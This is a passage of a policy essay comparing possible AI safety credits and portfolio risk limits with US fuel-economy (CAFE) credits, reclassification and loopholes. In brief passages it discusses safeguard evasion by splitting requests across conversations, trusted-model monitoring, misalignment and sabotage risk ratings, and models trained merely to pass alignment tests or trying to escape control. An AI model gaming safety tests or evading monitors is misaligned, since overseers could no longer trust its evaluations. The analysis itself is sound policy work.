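Brown and colleagues (2025) studied a related problem in *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries*. They found that a person can get around safeguards that consider each request alone by spreading harmless-looking requests across many separate conversations, and they recommended defences that keep track of a user's earlier requests. A developer can do that across all its own models, which is another argument for duties that cover the whole company.

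A limit on Larkfield's total risk would cover combinations of Larkfield's own models, but it might leave out the combination of its flagship with another developer's free model. In the pairs that worked best for Jones and colleagues, the frontier model and the weaker model came from different developers. The flagship could also become more dangerous without any change by Larkfield if a rival released a new model. Jones and colleagues therefore recommend that developers keep testing combinations for as long as a model is in use.

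Models can also make each other safer, which is the most convincing case for some sort of offset. Researchers have studied how a weaker, more trusted model can monitor a stronger one. Suppose Larkfield's research model has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and a monitor would prevent nine in ten such catastrophes. The research model's risk falls to 0.1 percent, and the portfolio's total risk also falls if the monitor adds little risk itself. Larkfield deserves credit for this, but the amount should depend on how much the monitor reduces the research model's risk. A harmless email sorter might have the same low risk score as the monitor without reducing that risk at all.

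### Weighting by users

CAFE gives a popular car more weight than a rare one because more copies burn more fuel. A regulator might want to weight AI models by their number of users in the same way, but whether that makes sense depends on the type of harm.

Suppose Larkfield's small model has 99 million users and its flagship has 1 million. Each year, serious mistakes by the small model harm one user in 10,000, or 9,900 people, and serious mistakes by the flagship harm one user in 100, or 10,000 people. The average rate weighted by users is 0.0199 percent, which gives the correct total of 19,900 people when multiplied by 100 million users. Halving either model's error rate would spare about 5,000 people, so Larkfield can fix whichever is cheaper. For everyday mistakes of roughly equal seriousness, weighting by users works as well as weighting by vehicles does for fuel economy.

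Now suppose that the same percentages are each model's chance of causing a catastrophe within a year, 0.01 percent for the small model and 1 percent for the flagship. The weighted average is still 0.02 percent, but the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1.01 percent, about fifty times higher. If the small model doubled its users, the average would fall to 0.015 percent even if neither model's risk had changed.

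The number of users affects catastrophic risk, since a model with more users is more likely to have one who wants to build a weapon. This effect belongs in the estimate of that model's own risk. It doesn't justify lowering the estimate for one model because most customers safely use another.

### Anthropic's attempts to assess the whole company

All these calculations need estimates of each model's risk and of how the risks overlap. Anthropic's risk reports are a useful test of whether a developer can produce such estimates, because they cover many models at once. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the third version of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, commits the company to publishing a risk report every three to six months. The reports cover every publicly available model, and internal models that Anthropic decides could add significant risk.

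That scope is close to a whole portfolio. In the February 2026 report, Anthropic aimed to evaluate how much catastrophic risk its AI systems pose in several categories, given the models' capabilities and its own safety measures. But Anthropic decides which internal models matter enough to include, so the reports may omit some risk that a legal limit on the whole portfolio would have to cover.

The results of risk assessments are mostly verbal ratings. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk of misaligned actions that contribute to a catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible" for the models Anthropic was selling in summer 2025. By August 2026, the company had raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Readers can tell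 that Anthropic thinks the risk has grown, but not whether it has doubled or grown tenfold, and a cap would depend on the difference.

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* breaks the argument about misalignment into many smaller claims. One is that severe misalignment affecting most of a model's behaviour, unnoticed by Anthropic, is "very unlikely". Another is that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment exists. Calculating a total risk would require turning these phrases into numbers. If "very unlikely" means between 1 and 10 percent, and the safeguards fail between 20 and 50 percent of the time, the chance of both is between 0.2 and 5 percent, a 25-fold range. These numbers are invented, but they are all reasonable readings of the words.

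Anthropic also does not assess every model in the same depth. In February it argued that the risk was very low for Claude Opus 4.6 "or a less capable Anthropic model", so its conclusion about its most capable model also covered the rest. The August section on misalignment is mostly about Mythos 5 and a model it calls Model 2, with about a page on the others.

This shortcut is sensible for checking that no model is very dangerous, though a less capable model could still have worse safeguards. It doesn't measure the total risk. In the example of twenty models, the highest individual risk is 0.1 percent, which equals the total only if all the models would fail together. If they fail independently, the total is about twenty times as high.

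A company-wide assessment can go wrong if a safeguard it relies on isn't working. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, reports that filters meant to stop help with biological weapons were off for eleven months, across 133 million exchanges with contractors. Anthropic did not know this when it published its February report, so its estimate assumed the filters were working, a mistake that checking the arithmetic would not have revealed. In August, it revised that report's verdict for the worse. The added danger may have been small, because contractors are probably less likely than anonymous members of the public to want a biological weapon.

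### What METR found in its reviews

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models and companies, has reviewed several of these reports. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR found that the evidence in the February report did not adequately support the "very low" rating for the risk from AI taking over the work of improving AI and other technologies. Claude had reached the top of the scale on most of the tests, so those tests were no longer informative, and the rating rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff members.

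In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the August section on misalignment for METR, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. This makes the rating much less useful for a portfolio limit, because models are becoming more capable and the limit would depend on those methods to detect when the risk had risen.

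The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions during the process.

METR had much more access for a further review in November, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, this time from the models Anthropic had on 15 July, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Two organisations could therefore both call the overall risk low and still disagree about whether a particular threshold had been crossed.

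Outsiders can't easily settle such disagreements. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. A legal limit would give the company a financial interest in which interpretation the regulator chose.

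METR has also tried to assess several companies together. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a one-month pilot study for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined misalignment risks from the AI agents they use internally. An outside organisation can therefore examine risk beyond a single product, including products that no customer sees. Producing a numerical estimate of that risk that would stand up in court is much harder.

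Cotra (2026), who has worked on METR's investigations, says in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI might try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but training may have just taught the models to do well on those tests. It is hard to put a confident upper limit on the risk even a few months ahead, because AI that improves AI could suddenly lead to much more capable systems. She also thinks companies' claims are mostly too vague to verify, and would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible.

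### Numerical thresholds and rough totals

Other industries use numerical limits for rare disasters. The US nuclear regulator's benchmark for serious damage to a reactor's core is one chance in 10,000 a year. Aviation guidance requires catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. These figures apply to each reactor or flight hour, so a country's total risk still depends on how many reactors it has or how many hours its airliners fly. If a country had 100 independent reactors that each just met the benchmark, the chance of core damage in at least one of them would be about 1 percent a year.

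Britain's Health and Safety Executive, in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), considers it intolerable for an industrial site to have more than a 1 in 5,000 chance each year of an accident that kills 50 or more people. The American state laws on AI use a similar number of casualties but don't set a probability. Each of the nine safer models in the worked example has a risk of 0.1 percent, which would be five times the British limit if the catastrophe killed that many people.

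Nuclear and aviation engineers can estimate small probabilities partly because they have decades of records on how often pumps, valves and engines fail. AI developers have no comparable records, and their products change every few months. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung argue that limits on risk are better in principle than limits on capability, because risk is what people care about, but harder to apply reliably. They recommend that companies decide how much risk is acceptable, use that figure to set limits on what their models can do without stronger safeguards, and rely mainly on those capability limits. If estimates improve, companies could use the risk figures more directly.

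This fits a common reply to sceptics, that rough totals can still guide decisions. If the estimate of 1 percent for the riskiest of the ten models could be wrong by a factor of three either way, the chance of at least one catastrophe is between 1.2 and 3.9 percent. That range is wide, but the same model is the largest source of risk throughout it, so the developer knows what to fix first. Cutting that model's risk from 1 percent to 0.1 percent would reduce the total almost as much as withdrawing the other nine. A rough total also shows that twenty slightly risky models deserve more concern than one such model, which a developer could miss by looking at each separately.

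The reply is right about decisions of this kind, but a legal cap needs more precision. If the limit were 2 percent, nobody could tell whether this developer complied. Offsetting needs even more precision, because it depends on the difference between two uncertain numbers. Suppose Larkfield wants to let one model's risk rise from 0.1 to 0.2 percent and offers to cut another's from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. If each estimate could be wrong by a factor of three, the regulator can't tell whether the exchange would raise or lower the risk to the public.

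## Saving, moving and selling credits

A regulator needs a common unit to offset one product against another, and in CAFE that unit is the credit. A carmaker earns one credit per vehicle for each tenth of a mile per gallon by which its fleet beats its standard. It can save credits for another year (banking), move them to another of its own fleets (transfer) or sell them to another company (trading). Banking is nearly as old as CAFE. Congress added transfers and trading in 2007, and both began with model year 2011.

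### How a carmaker uses its credits

Under the U.S. Code, a carmaker that earns a credit can use it in any of the next five model years or apply it to any of the previous three. Applying credits to earlier years amounts to borrowing, because a company that misses its standard this year can avoid a fine if the government accepts its plan to earn enough credits over the next three years.

Transfers have tighter limits. CAFE divides vehicles into three fleets: cars built in the United States, imported cars and light trucks. From model year 2018 on, transferred credits can raise a fleet's average by at most 2 mpg. A carmaker also can't use transferred or purchased credits to reach the separate minimum for cars built in the United States.

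NHTSA converts credits when they move between fleets or companies, because a tenth of a mile per gallon doesn't always save the same amount of fuel. An extra mile per gallon saves about twice as much fuel on a 28 mpg truck as on a 40 mpg car, so it takes about two car credits to replace one truck credit when covering a truck shortfall. The conversion is meant to preserve the total oil saved, as Congress required for trades.

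Suppose a carmaker sells 100,000 cars and 100,000 trucks every year, and all of them travel the same distance. In model year 2020 its cars average 41 mpg against a standard of 40, which earns it ten credits per car, or a million in total.

| Model year | What happens | Car credits used | Car credits left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Cars beat their standard by 1 mpg | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| 2021 | Cars miss their standard by 0.4 mpg | 400,000 | 600,000 |
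| 2022 | Trucks miss their 28 mpg standard by 0.2 mpg | 421,000 | 179,000 |
| 2023 | The company sells credits to a rival | 100,000 | 79,000 |
| After 2025 | The remaining credits expire | 79,000 | 0 |

The truck shortfall in 2022 is only 200,000 credits, but after conversion it uses up more than twice that many car credits.

There is a good case for this flexibility. Carmakers redesign a vehicle only every few years, while the standard may rise annually. Banking lets a company improve a car substantially in one redesign and use the surplus credits to comply until the next. Trading shifts improvements to the companies that can make them most cheaply. It also rewards companies for exceeding the standard, which a simple pass-or-fail rule doesn't.

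### Credits for fuel that nobody saved

This case depends on credits measuring fuel accurately. They failed to do so most clearly for flexible-fuel vehicles, which can run on gasoline or on a blend that is mostly ethanol. Congress wanted more of these vehicles, so it gave carmakers generous fuel-economy ratings for building them.

Take a vehicle that gets 25 mpg on gasoline and 15 mpg on alcohol fuel, which the official method counted as 100 mpg. The method then assumed that the owner drove half the miles on each fuel:

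1 ÷ (0.5 ÷ 25 + 0.5 ÷ 100) = 40 mpg

The carmaker therefore raised the vehicle's rating from 25 to 40 mpg by fitting parts that cost perhaps $100 to $200. But few filling stations sold the ethanol blend, and most owners bought gasoline, on which the vehicles still got 25 mpg.

Congress limited how much a company could gain this way to 1.2 mpg per fleet for most of the programme's life, and phased out the allowance after model year 2019. When the truck standard was 20.7 mpg, a company using the full allowance could still sell trucks that averaged 19.5 mpg, which burned about 6 percent more fuel than trucks that met the standard.

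The economists Soren Anderson and James Sallee used this loophole in 2011 to estimate the cost of improving fuel economy. They reasoned that a carmaker will use the loophole until doing so costs as much as a genuine improvement. For companies that made some flexible-fuel vehicles but had not reached the limit, the cost of using the loophole further therefore indicated the cost of improving their other vehicles. Anderson and Sallee put the cost of tightening the standard by 1 mpg at $9 to $27 per vehicle, well below the $55 fine for missing it by that much. The estimate covers small changes at a time when the standards were fairly undemanding, so a large increase would have cost more per mile per gallon. But it suggests that the country gave up fuel savings that carmakers could have provided cheaply.

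Off-cycle credits, the EPA's allowances for devices whose benefits don't show up in laboratory tests, had a related problem. For many of these devices, the EPA published a fixed allowance that a carmaker could claim by installing the device. A carmaker got the same allowance for a system that stops the engine at red lights whether the driver used it in heavy traffic, where it saves fuel, or switched it off every morning.

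The right rating for an electric car depends on the programme's aim. Electric cars use almost no oil, so a very high rating makes more sense if the aim is to save oil than if it is to save energy. Consumer Reports expected electric cars to count as roughly 300 to 400 mpg in 2027. A large part of that came from the Department of Energy multiplying the ratings by a "fuel content factor". Notebookcheck, a technology news site, gives the factor as 1 ÷ 0.15, or about 6.7. The same 0.15 inflated the ratings of alcohol-fuelled cars.

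A federal appeals court ruled that the department had no authority to include the factor. The ruling took legal effect on 5 September 2025, according to the Department of Energy (2026). The department had planned to phase the factor out, but, CBT News reports, it told carmakers in February 2026 that it would remove the factor immediately. In June, the EPA instructed companies to use the lower values for model year 2026, according to DieselNet's *US DOE reduces CAFE fuel economy values for electric vehicles* (2026). Without the factor, an unchanged car's rating would drop from 350 mpg to about 52 mpg.

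### What a credit is worth

A carmaker has little reason to pay more for credits than the fine it would avoid. For years the fine was $5.50 per vehicle for each tenth of a mile per gallon below the standard. In 2022, after a long legal dispute, NHTSA raised the fine to $14 for model years 2019 to 2021. According to CBT News at the time, Tesla stood to gain the most because it sold only electric cars and had plenty of credits to sell.

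The value of a credit therefore depends on the car's rating and the fine, both of which the government sets. In the next example, a carmaker with a standard of 40 mpg sells the credits from one electric car to a carmaker whose fleet averages 29 mpg against a standard of 30. All the vehicles travel the same distance.

| Electric car's rating | Fine per tenth of a mpg | Credits the seller earns | Fines the buyer avoids |
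|---|---|---|---|
| 350 mpg | $14 | 3,100 | About $2,700 |
| 52.5 mpg | $14 | 125 | About $725 |
| 52.5 mpg | $0 | 125 | $0 |

At the higher rating, the conversion reduces the seller's 3,100 credits to about 193 in the buyer's fleet, and each of those saves the buyer a $14 fine. Without the conversion, the credits from one electric car would allow far more gasoline use than the car replaced.

Actual prices are hard to find because buyers and sellers seldom publish them, but Tesla's accounts give some idea of the amounts. CarExpert, an Australian car site, reports that Tesla earned $2.76 billion from credits in 2024, or roughly $1,500 for each of the about 1.8 million cars it delivered that year. The total includes credits from other countries and other American programmes, so CAFE accounts for only part. The news site Electrek (2025) cites an estimate that as much as half of Tesla's credit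 revenue came from its US sales.

Some companies paid fines instead of buying credits, evidently because they found credits too expensive, too scarce or too useful to a competitor. CarExpert, citing Reuters, puts Stellantis's CAFE fines at almost $600 million between 2016 and 2020, and General Motors' at $128 million for 2016 and 2017.

Credit sales did help a new company challenge established ones. In 2020, its first profitable year, Tesla made $721 million in profit and took in about $1.6 billion from credits, so it would have lost money without them. Supporters can reasonably say that the credits rewarded early investment. NHTSA calls the sales a "windfall" for companies that make only electric cars, paid for with money that other carmakers could have spent on improving their own vehicles. They could have, but they chose to buy credits, presumably because improving their vehicles would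 have cost more.

A better objection is that credit buyers often paid for cars that the seller would have built anyway. Tesla had no gasoline cars to improve. The credit income probably let it sell more electric cars at lower prices, and those extra cars saved oil. But every credit it sold let another company's fleet burn more gasoline, even if the credit came from a car that Tesla would have sold without the income.

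### The end of fines and trading

Congress reduced the fine to zero in July 2025. NHTSA then told carmakers that it would charge no fines for model year 2022 or later. NPR describes the cut as "effectively defanging" the standards, which legally remained in effect for another year. A carmaker now has no immediate reason to buy credits, though it might still want them in case a later Congress brings fines back.

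NHTSA also stopped sending carmakers the letters that confirm whether they have complied. The agency told companies it would resume sending them after it revised the standards, Electrek reports. Companies that had beaten the standard and expected to sell the surplus were left with credits of doubtful value.

In December 2025, NHTSA then proposed a rule that would have ended credit sales between carmakers from model year 2028, according to Gibson Dunn's *NHTSA Proposes Overhaul of Fuel Economy Standards* (2025). Carmakers would still have been able to bank credits and transfer them within their own fleets. The statute helps to explain the difference, because it gives companies a right to bank credits and requires NHTSA to run a transfer programme, but lets it choose whether to allow trading.

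The final rule of September 2026 outlaws the trades, according to Carscoops' *Trump Administration Slashes MPG Standards, But Is It A False Economy?* (2026). The White House said that credit sales had "artificially propped up the EV industry" at other carmakers' expense. The ban's starting date may have changed since the proposal. NHTSA had proposed 2028 for both the ban and the new vehicle classes, but ABC News' *Trump administration rolls back fuel economy standards for automakers* (2026) gives 2030 for the classes.

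The ban makes little difference while there are no fines. If Congress restored them, carmakers still couldn't trade credits until NHTSA wrote another rule. Roll Call reports that Tesla's shares fell after the announcement, though the rule also cut the standards that had made other carmakers need electric cars.

Lowering past standards could also give a company credits for cars it sold years ago and reduce the value of credits that other companies had bought or saved, unless NHTSA prevented it. If a carmaker's cars averaged 38 mpg against a standard of 40, and NHTSA later lowered that standard to 35, a shortfall of 20 credits per car would become a surplus of 30. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) called the proposed changes to completed model years an "unprecedented retroactive change".

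NHTSA also argues that it may not consider credit trading when deciding how strict the standards should be, an interpretation it set out in a June 2025 notice (NHTSA 2025). Under this interpretation, trading lowers carmakers' compliance costs but can't justify a stricter standard, so carmakers keep the savings and the country gets no extra fuel economy. A legislature that created credits for AI could avoid this by requiring the regulator to consider them when setting standards.

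### What a safety credit would measure

No AI law in force creates credits that a developer can save or sell. Suppose one did, and it limited each model to 6 of Larkfield's invented risk points and gave the developer a credit each year for every point below the limit. Larkfield's flagship has 4 points and its small model has 1, so together they earn 7 credits a year. The research model has 10 points and needs 4 credits, so Larkfield can save the other 3.

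| Year | Research model's points | Credits it needs | Credits earned by the other models | Credits left in the bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| 2 | 13 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| 3 | 16 | 10 | 7 | 0 |

Over three years, the research model has become much more dangerous and Larkfield has not made anything safer. The email sorter earns 5 credits every year only because it is an email sorter. Tesla's position was similar, except that its electric cars replaced some gasoline cars.

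A regulator could limit credits to improvements the developer would not have made anyway. But it would have to guess which those were, and Larkfield would have a reason to describe its original plans as riskier than they were.

The regulator would also have to decide what evidence earns a credit, and the options have loopholes much like those in the car industry's rules. It might reward a developer for having a safeguard, as Congress rewarded carmakers for flexible-fuel engines. Under that rule, Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons would presumably have earned credits during the eleven months when they were off for contractors. If the regulator instead published a list of approved measures, each worth a fixed number of credits, developers would adopt the cheapest ones. If it relied on test scores, a developer could train its models to pass the tests.

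Regulators could respond with audits, as Congress eventually phased out the allowance for flexible-fuel vehicles. But Congress took decades to make that correction, and the country could tolerate the extra gasoline use in the meantime. A safety credit that overstated a safeguard might allow a catastrophe before anyone corrected it.

### Saving and borrowing safety

Arithmetic gives some support to banking for catastrophic risk, even though a safe year in the past doesn't protect anyone now. Suppose the limit is a 1 percent chance of catastrophe each year. A developer with a 0.5 percent chance in the first year and a 1.5 percent chance in the second has a 1.99 percent chance of at least one catastrophe over the two years, the same as a developer that stays at 1 percent in both. If the harm and the quality of the estimates stayed constant, people at the start would have little reason to prefer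 one developer to the other.

The harms that AI models could cause change from one generation to the next. Last year's flagship might have been able to cause an accident that killed 100 people, while this year's might be able to help start a pandemic. A developer could then use an unused half a percent of risk from the first model to allow a half-percent risk of something far worse. NHTSA can convert car credits into truck credits because it knows how much fuel each represents, but nobody has a comparable rate for converting credits between generations of models.

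The timing is also a problem. Larkfield would most want to use its credits when a competitor released a stronger model and Larkfield had to respond quickly. Its competitors might do the same, so the extra risk would come when every company was already in a hurry. Carmakers may also use their credits in the same year, but then the country just burns somewhat more fuel that year and less in others.

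A regulator could make credits expire after, say, six months. This would limit the damage but also remove most of the benefit, because a developer would have little time to use what it had saved.

Borrowing credits is worse than saving them. Under a rule like CAFE's, Larkfield could run its research model above the limit now and promise to earn the missing credits over the next three years. Until 2025, a carmaker that broke such a promise owed a fine. But if Larkfield's model causes a catastrophe in the first year, no later improvement can make up for it, and the company may no longer exist to pay for the damage.

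### Buying compliance

Trading would let Larkfield keep its research model by paying another developer to reduce its own risk. In the best case, the other developer has a dangerous model that it can fix for less than Larkfield would spend fixing its own. Larkfield pays for the fix, the other model's risk falls by as much as Larkfield's exceeds the limit, and the expected number of catastrophes is the same as if Larkfield had met the limit. The price of credits would also reveal what safety costs, which developers now have little reason to disclose.

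Larkfield could much more easily buy credits from a company that never had a dangerous model. If every harmless email sorter earns 5 credits, dozens of small firms could sell them, and the price would fall to almost nothing. The regulator could prevent this by letting only developers of frontier models sell credits, but those developers could then profit from releasing weak models alongside their strong ones.

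Even honest trades would tend to concentrate the risk. The company willing to pay most for permission to exceed a limit is probably the one with the most to gain from its model, and that model may well be the most capable. For fuel use, it doesn't matter if one company makes all the pickups, but a single AI model allowed to exceed a limit using credits from ten safer models might be able to do more damage than the ten could have done together.

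Credits reward the seller and let the buyer exceed a limit, but governments can provide the reward without giving that permission. For example, they could pay prizes for better safety methods or fund developers that share working safeguards with competitors. This would cost taxpayers money, whereas other carmakers paid for Tesla's credits. A levy on frontier developers could raise the money instead, and paying it would not exempt any model from its limit.

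Penalties would set the value of AI credits just as they do for cars. New York's fine for breaking a safety framework is at most $3 million per violation. If the state let a developer buy credits to cover a violation, the developer would have little reason to pay more than that. Most of the duties begin at $500 million in annual revenue, and $3 million is 0.6 percent of that. A government that can block a model's release doesn't have this problem, as long as it doesn't also sell exemptions.

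### Trading computing power

Permits for computing power would be easier to design, because operations can be added together and outsiders have a better chance of counting them than of measuring risk. Dean and Larsen's proposal, which would limit the share of a company's computing that goes into making AI more capable, already depends on logs that could support such a count. A government could go further and cap the total number of operations used for this work, then give each developer permits for part of it. Larkfield could then buy permits from a developer that didn't need them without raising the cap.

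Unlike CAFE, this would be a cap. It would also avoid the email-sorter problem, because a company couldn't create permits by releasing harmless products. A start-up could enter the market by buying permits, whereas a fixed limit for each company might favour established companies.

But the risk could still rise. Developers that get the most capability from each operation can afford to pay the most for credits, so trading would tend to move computing to them. The same total amount of computing would then produce stronger models. Some dangerous models also need relatively little computing, as Larkfield's research model does.

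Saving permits would make this worse, because developers keep finding ways to train better models with the same amount of computing. If Larkfield saved a permit for 10^25 operations in 2026 and used it in 2028, it could probably train a considerably more capable model than it could have in 2026. The regulator could reduce the amount of computing each saved permit allows every year, but it would need to know how fast training methods were improving. The developers that would hold the permits have much of the evidence on that.

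## Moving a product into an easier class

A carmaker can sometimes comply more cheaply by reclassifying a vehicle than by earning or buying credits. It changes the vehicle or its label so that it falls into a class with an easier standard. Under CAFE, that class is light trucks, which now includes about two-thirds of new cars, vans, SUVs and pickups. Any rule that treats one class of product more leniently gives companies a reason to move products into it, whether or not the rule allows averaging, and AI rules have several such class boundaries.

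### What counts as a light truck

A pickup that hauls heavy loads needs a stronger frame and engine than a family car, so a standard that was demanding for cars could have been impossible for trucks. Congress therefore told NHTSA to set separate standards for cars and trucks. The statute, which NHTSA quotes in its December 2025 proposal, defines a passenger automobile as one "manufactured primarily for transporting not more than 10 individuals". A vehicle that fits this description still counts as a truck if it has a significant off-road feature and either four-wheel drive or a rated weight, fully loaded, of more than 6,000 pounds.

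When NHTSA wrote the detailed tests in 1977, it took "primarily" to mean "chiefly". Reading it as "substantially" would have made nearly every vehicle a passenger automobile, because nearly every vehicle carries people. Under the tests, a vehicle qualified as a truck if it had an open bed, living quarters, more room for cargo than for passengers, or seats that the owner could take out to leave a flat floor. NHTSA meant the seat test for passenger vans that had the same chassis, springs and suspension as cargo vans. It later widened the test, which now covers any vehicle with three rows of seats if the back rows fold or come out to leave a flat floor.

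The off-road test uses five measurements, and a vehicle has to pass only four.

| Measurement | Minimum | What a low figure risks |
|---|---|---|
| Approach angle | 28 degrees | The nose hits the slope ahead |
| Breakover angle | 14 degrees | The underside catches on a crest |
| Departure angle | 20 degrees | The tail drags on the way down |
| Running clearance | 20 cm | The body scrapes on rocks |
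| Axle clearance | 18 cm | The axle scrapes on rocks |

Ford and International Harvester, which both sold off-road vehicles at the time, told NHTSA that these measurements would separate such vehicles from ordinary ones.

### Why one move can help two fleets

Suppose a carmaker sells 80,000 cars at 28 mpg, 20,000 station wagons at 25 mpg and 80,000 pickups at 20 mpg. The old standards of 27.5 mpg for cars and 20.7 mpg for trucks apply.

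| How the wagons count | Car fleet average | Truck fleet average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| As cars | 27.3 mpg | 20.0 mpg | Misses both standards |
| As trucks | 28.0 mpg | 20.8 mpg | Meets both standards |
| As trucks, after a redesign that lowers them to 24.5 mpg | 28.0 mpg | 20.8 mpg | Meets both standards |

The wagon is less efficient than the company's other cars but more efficient than its pickups, so moving it raises both averages. The company now meets both standards instead of neither, although no vehicle uses less fuel. In the last row, the carmaker has raised the wagon's body to pass the off-road test, which makes the wagon less aerodynamic. The company still complies, but if each wagon travels 10,000 miles a year, the wagons together burn about 163,000 more gallons annually than before.

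### Wagons, minivans and crossovers

Light trucks made up 19.3 percent of the market in 1975. NHTSA puts their present share at 64.7 percent in one passage of its proposal and 68 percent in another. The agency says separate standards for cars and trucks led carmakers to nearly stop making station wagons, which counted as cars, and replace them with minivans and crossovers, which mostly counted as trucks. A crossover looks like an SUV but is usually built like a car.

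A maker may alter or label a vehicle to get it into the easier class, which is gaming. Other vehicles belong there, as a pickup used on a building site does. A vehicle may also end up there because the people who wrote the definition never imagined its kind, so an old test gives a strange result even if nobody set out to exploit it.

The minivan is mostly a case of an outdated definition. Chrysler introduced its version for the 1984 model year, with front-wheel drive and removable seats. It also sold a cargo version, so the minivan had some claim to the easier class, but most buyers used it as they would have used a large wagon. Chrysler certainly benefited from the easier standard, but the minivan suited families well and would have been a good idea without it.

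The Chrysler PT Cruiser, which went on sale in 2000, is harder to defend. It was a small hatchback that shared parts with the Neon, a compact car. Its rear seats came out to leave a flat floor, so it counted as a light truck for CAFE and helped to offset Chrysler's less efficient trucks, much as the wagon does in the table. The removable seats could be useful to owners, so they don't by themselves prove gaming. Still, classifying the car as a truck had little to do with why trucks had an easier standard.

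The evidence of intent is better for the Subaru Outback. The New York Times reported in January 2004 that Subaru was altering the next Outback to meet the light-truck definition, partly by raising its ground clearance. Subaru was changing the sedan as well as the wagon. Some wagon buyers drive on rough tracks, but few people choose a sedan for that. Subaru reclassified the car deliberately, although this was legal and some customers may have liked the extra height.

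NHTSA's data on model year 2024 suggest that such designs have become common. Of the vehicles that qualified as off-road trucks by passing exactly four of the five measurements, 98.9 percent failed on approach angle, and the rest came from a single model line. About two-thirds had an approach angle below 20 degrees, and some were as low as 14. A low nose reduces drag on the highway but makes a vehicle much worse off the road, because the nose meets obstacles first. Vehicles that people do buy for rough ground, such as the Jeep Wrangler and Ford Bronco, have a higher approach angle.

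NHTSA concludes that most vehicles in the truck class "cannot realistically operate off road and have little value moving cargo". It also believes that carmakers added features solely to meet the definition. As elsewhere in its proposal, the agency had a reason to emphasise distortions, but here it is criticising its own definition, and anyone can measure the angles. The figures show convincingly that the class no longer does what Congress wanted, but they are weaker evidence about motive. A carmaker might build a tall vehicle because buyers like to sit high, give it a low nose to save fuel, and find that it passes the other four tests.

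### Vehicles too heavy for the programme

A vehicle can also fall outside CAFE if it is heavy enough. The programme covers vehicles rated at up to 8,500 pounds, including the passengers and cargo they can carry. In the early 2000s, the Hummer H2 and the Ford Excursion both exceeded that limit, so their fuel use didn't count towards any carmaker's average, even though people drove them as family vehicles. Heavier vehicles generally burn more fuel, so the limit exempted some of the vehicles that used the most fuel.

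NHTSA closed much of this gap from model year 2011 by adding passenger vehicles rated between 8,501 and 10,000 pounds to the programme. Most heavy pickups are still outside it and have separate standards. The weight limit reasonably exempted work vehicles, such as trucks that tow heavy equipment every day, but it worked badly once carmakers began selling vehicles of that weight to families. The Hummer's weight alone doesn't show that General Motors built it to escape the rules, because buyers wanted a huge vehicle.

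### Whether buyers wanted them anyway

If Americans simply prefer tall vehicles, the rise of the light truck may owe little to CAFE. International sales support this explanation. According to the International Energy Agency, SUVs made up 48 percent of car sales worldwide in 2023, many of them in countries without America's division between cars and light trucks. An American legal definition can't explain why families in Europe and China buy SUVs, though the comparison is imperfect because carmakers design some models for several markets at once and other countries' rules have also favoured heavier cars.

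Buyers' choices also depend on what carmakers offer. In the 1970s, a family with four children could buy a large station wagon. CAFE made that wagon expensive for its maker to sell because the wagon lowered the average fuel economy of the maker's cars, while a minivan or SUV of similar size fell under the easier truck standard. Economist Paul Godek argued in the *Journal of Law and Economics* in 1997 that the standards had pushed buyers from large cars towards light trucks. It is hard to say how many buyers would have switched anyway, since the minivan was new and fuel had become cheaper.

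The timing of later changes doesn't settle the matter either. NHTSA finds no clear trend in the truck share in the years before its 2010 and 2012 rules, and a steep, steady rise afterward. Standards tightened from model year 2011, which made the easier class more valuable. But fuel prices also fell sharply in 2014, and SUVs became more efficient, so choosing an SUV cost drivers less.

A better way to separate regulation from demand is to look for products just on the favourable side of a legal line. Buyers may want a tall car, but they have no reason to prefer a clearance of 20 cm to one of 19.5 cm. In *Car Notches* (2012), James Sallee and Joel Slemrod used this method on policies with fuel-economy cut-offs, including the US tax on inefficient cars. They found that carmakers fine-tuned ratings so that cars just qualified for better treatment. This shows that carmakers will make small design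 changes to cross a legal line. The study covered mpg ratings, not ground clearance, so it doesn't measure how many wagons became trucks.

NHTSA's account combines both explanations. Consumers came to prefer tall vehicles, which had trouble meeting the standards for cars, and carmakers then added enough truck features to escape those standards. This is the most plausible reading of the evidence. Demand explains most of the popularity of tall vehicles, and the class boundary explains some of their details and probably part of their growth, though nobody has a reliable figure for how much.

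### The new tests for trucks

In December 2025, NHTSA proposed performance-based tests for model year 2028 that would judge a vehicle more by what it can do than by which parts it has. The off-road test would drop axle clearance because it mostly concerns one type of axle. A vehicle would have to meet the requirements for all four remaining measurements, including the 28-degree approach angle. Four-wheel drive and all-wheel drive would still count equally because the agency could no longer find a clear difference in how well they perform off-road.

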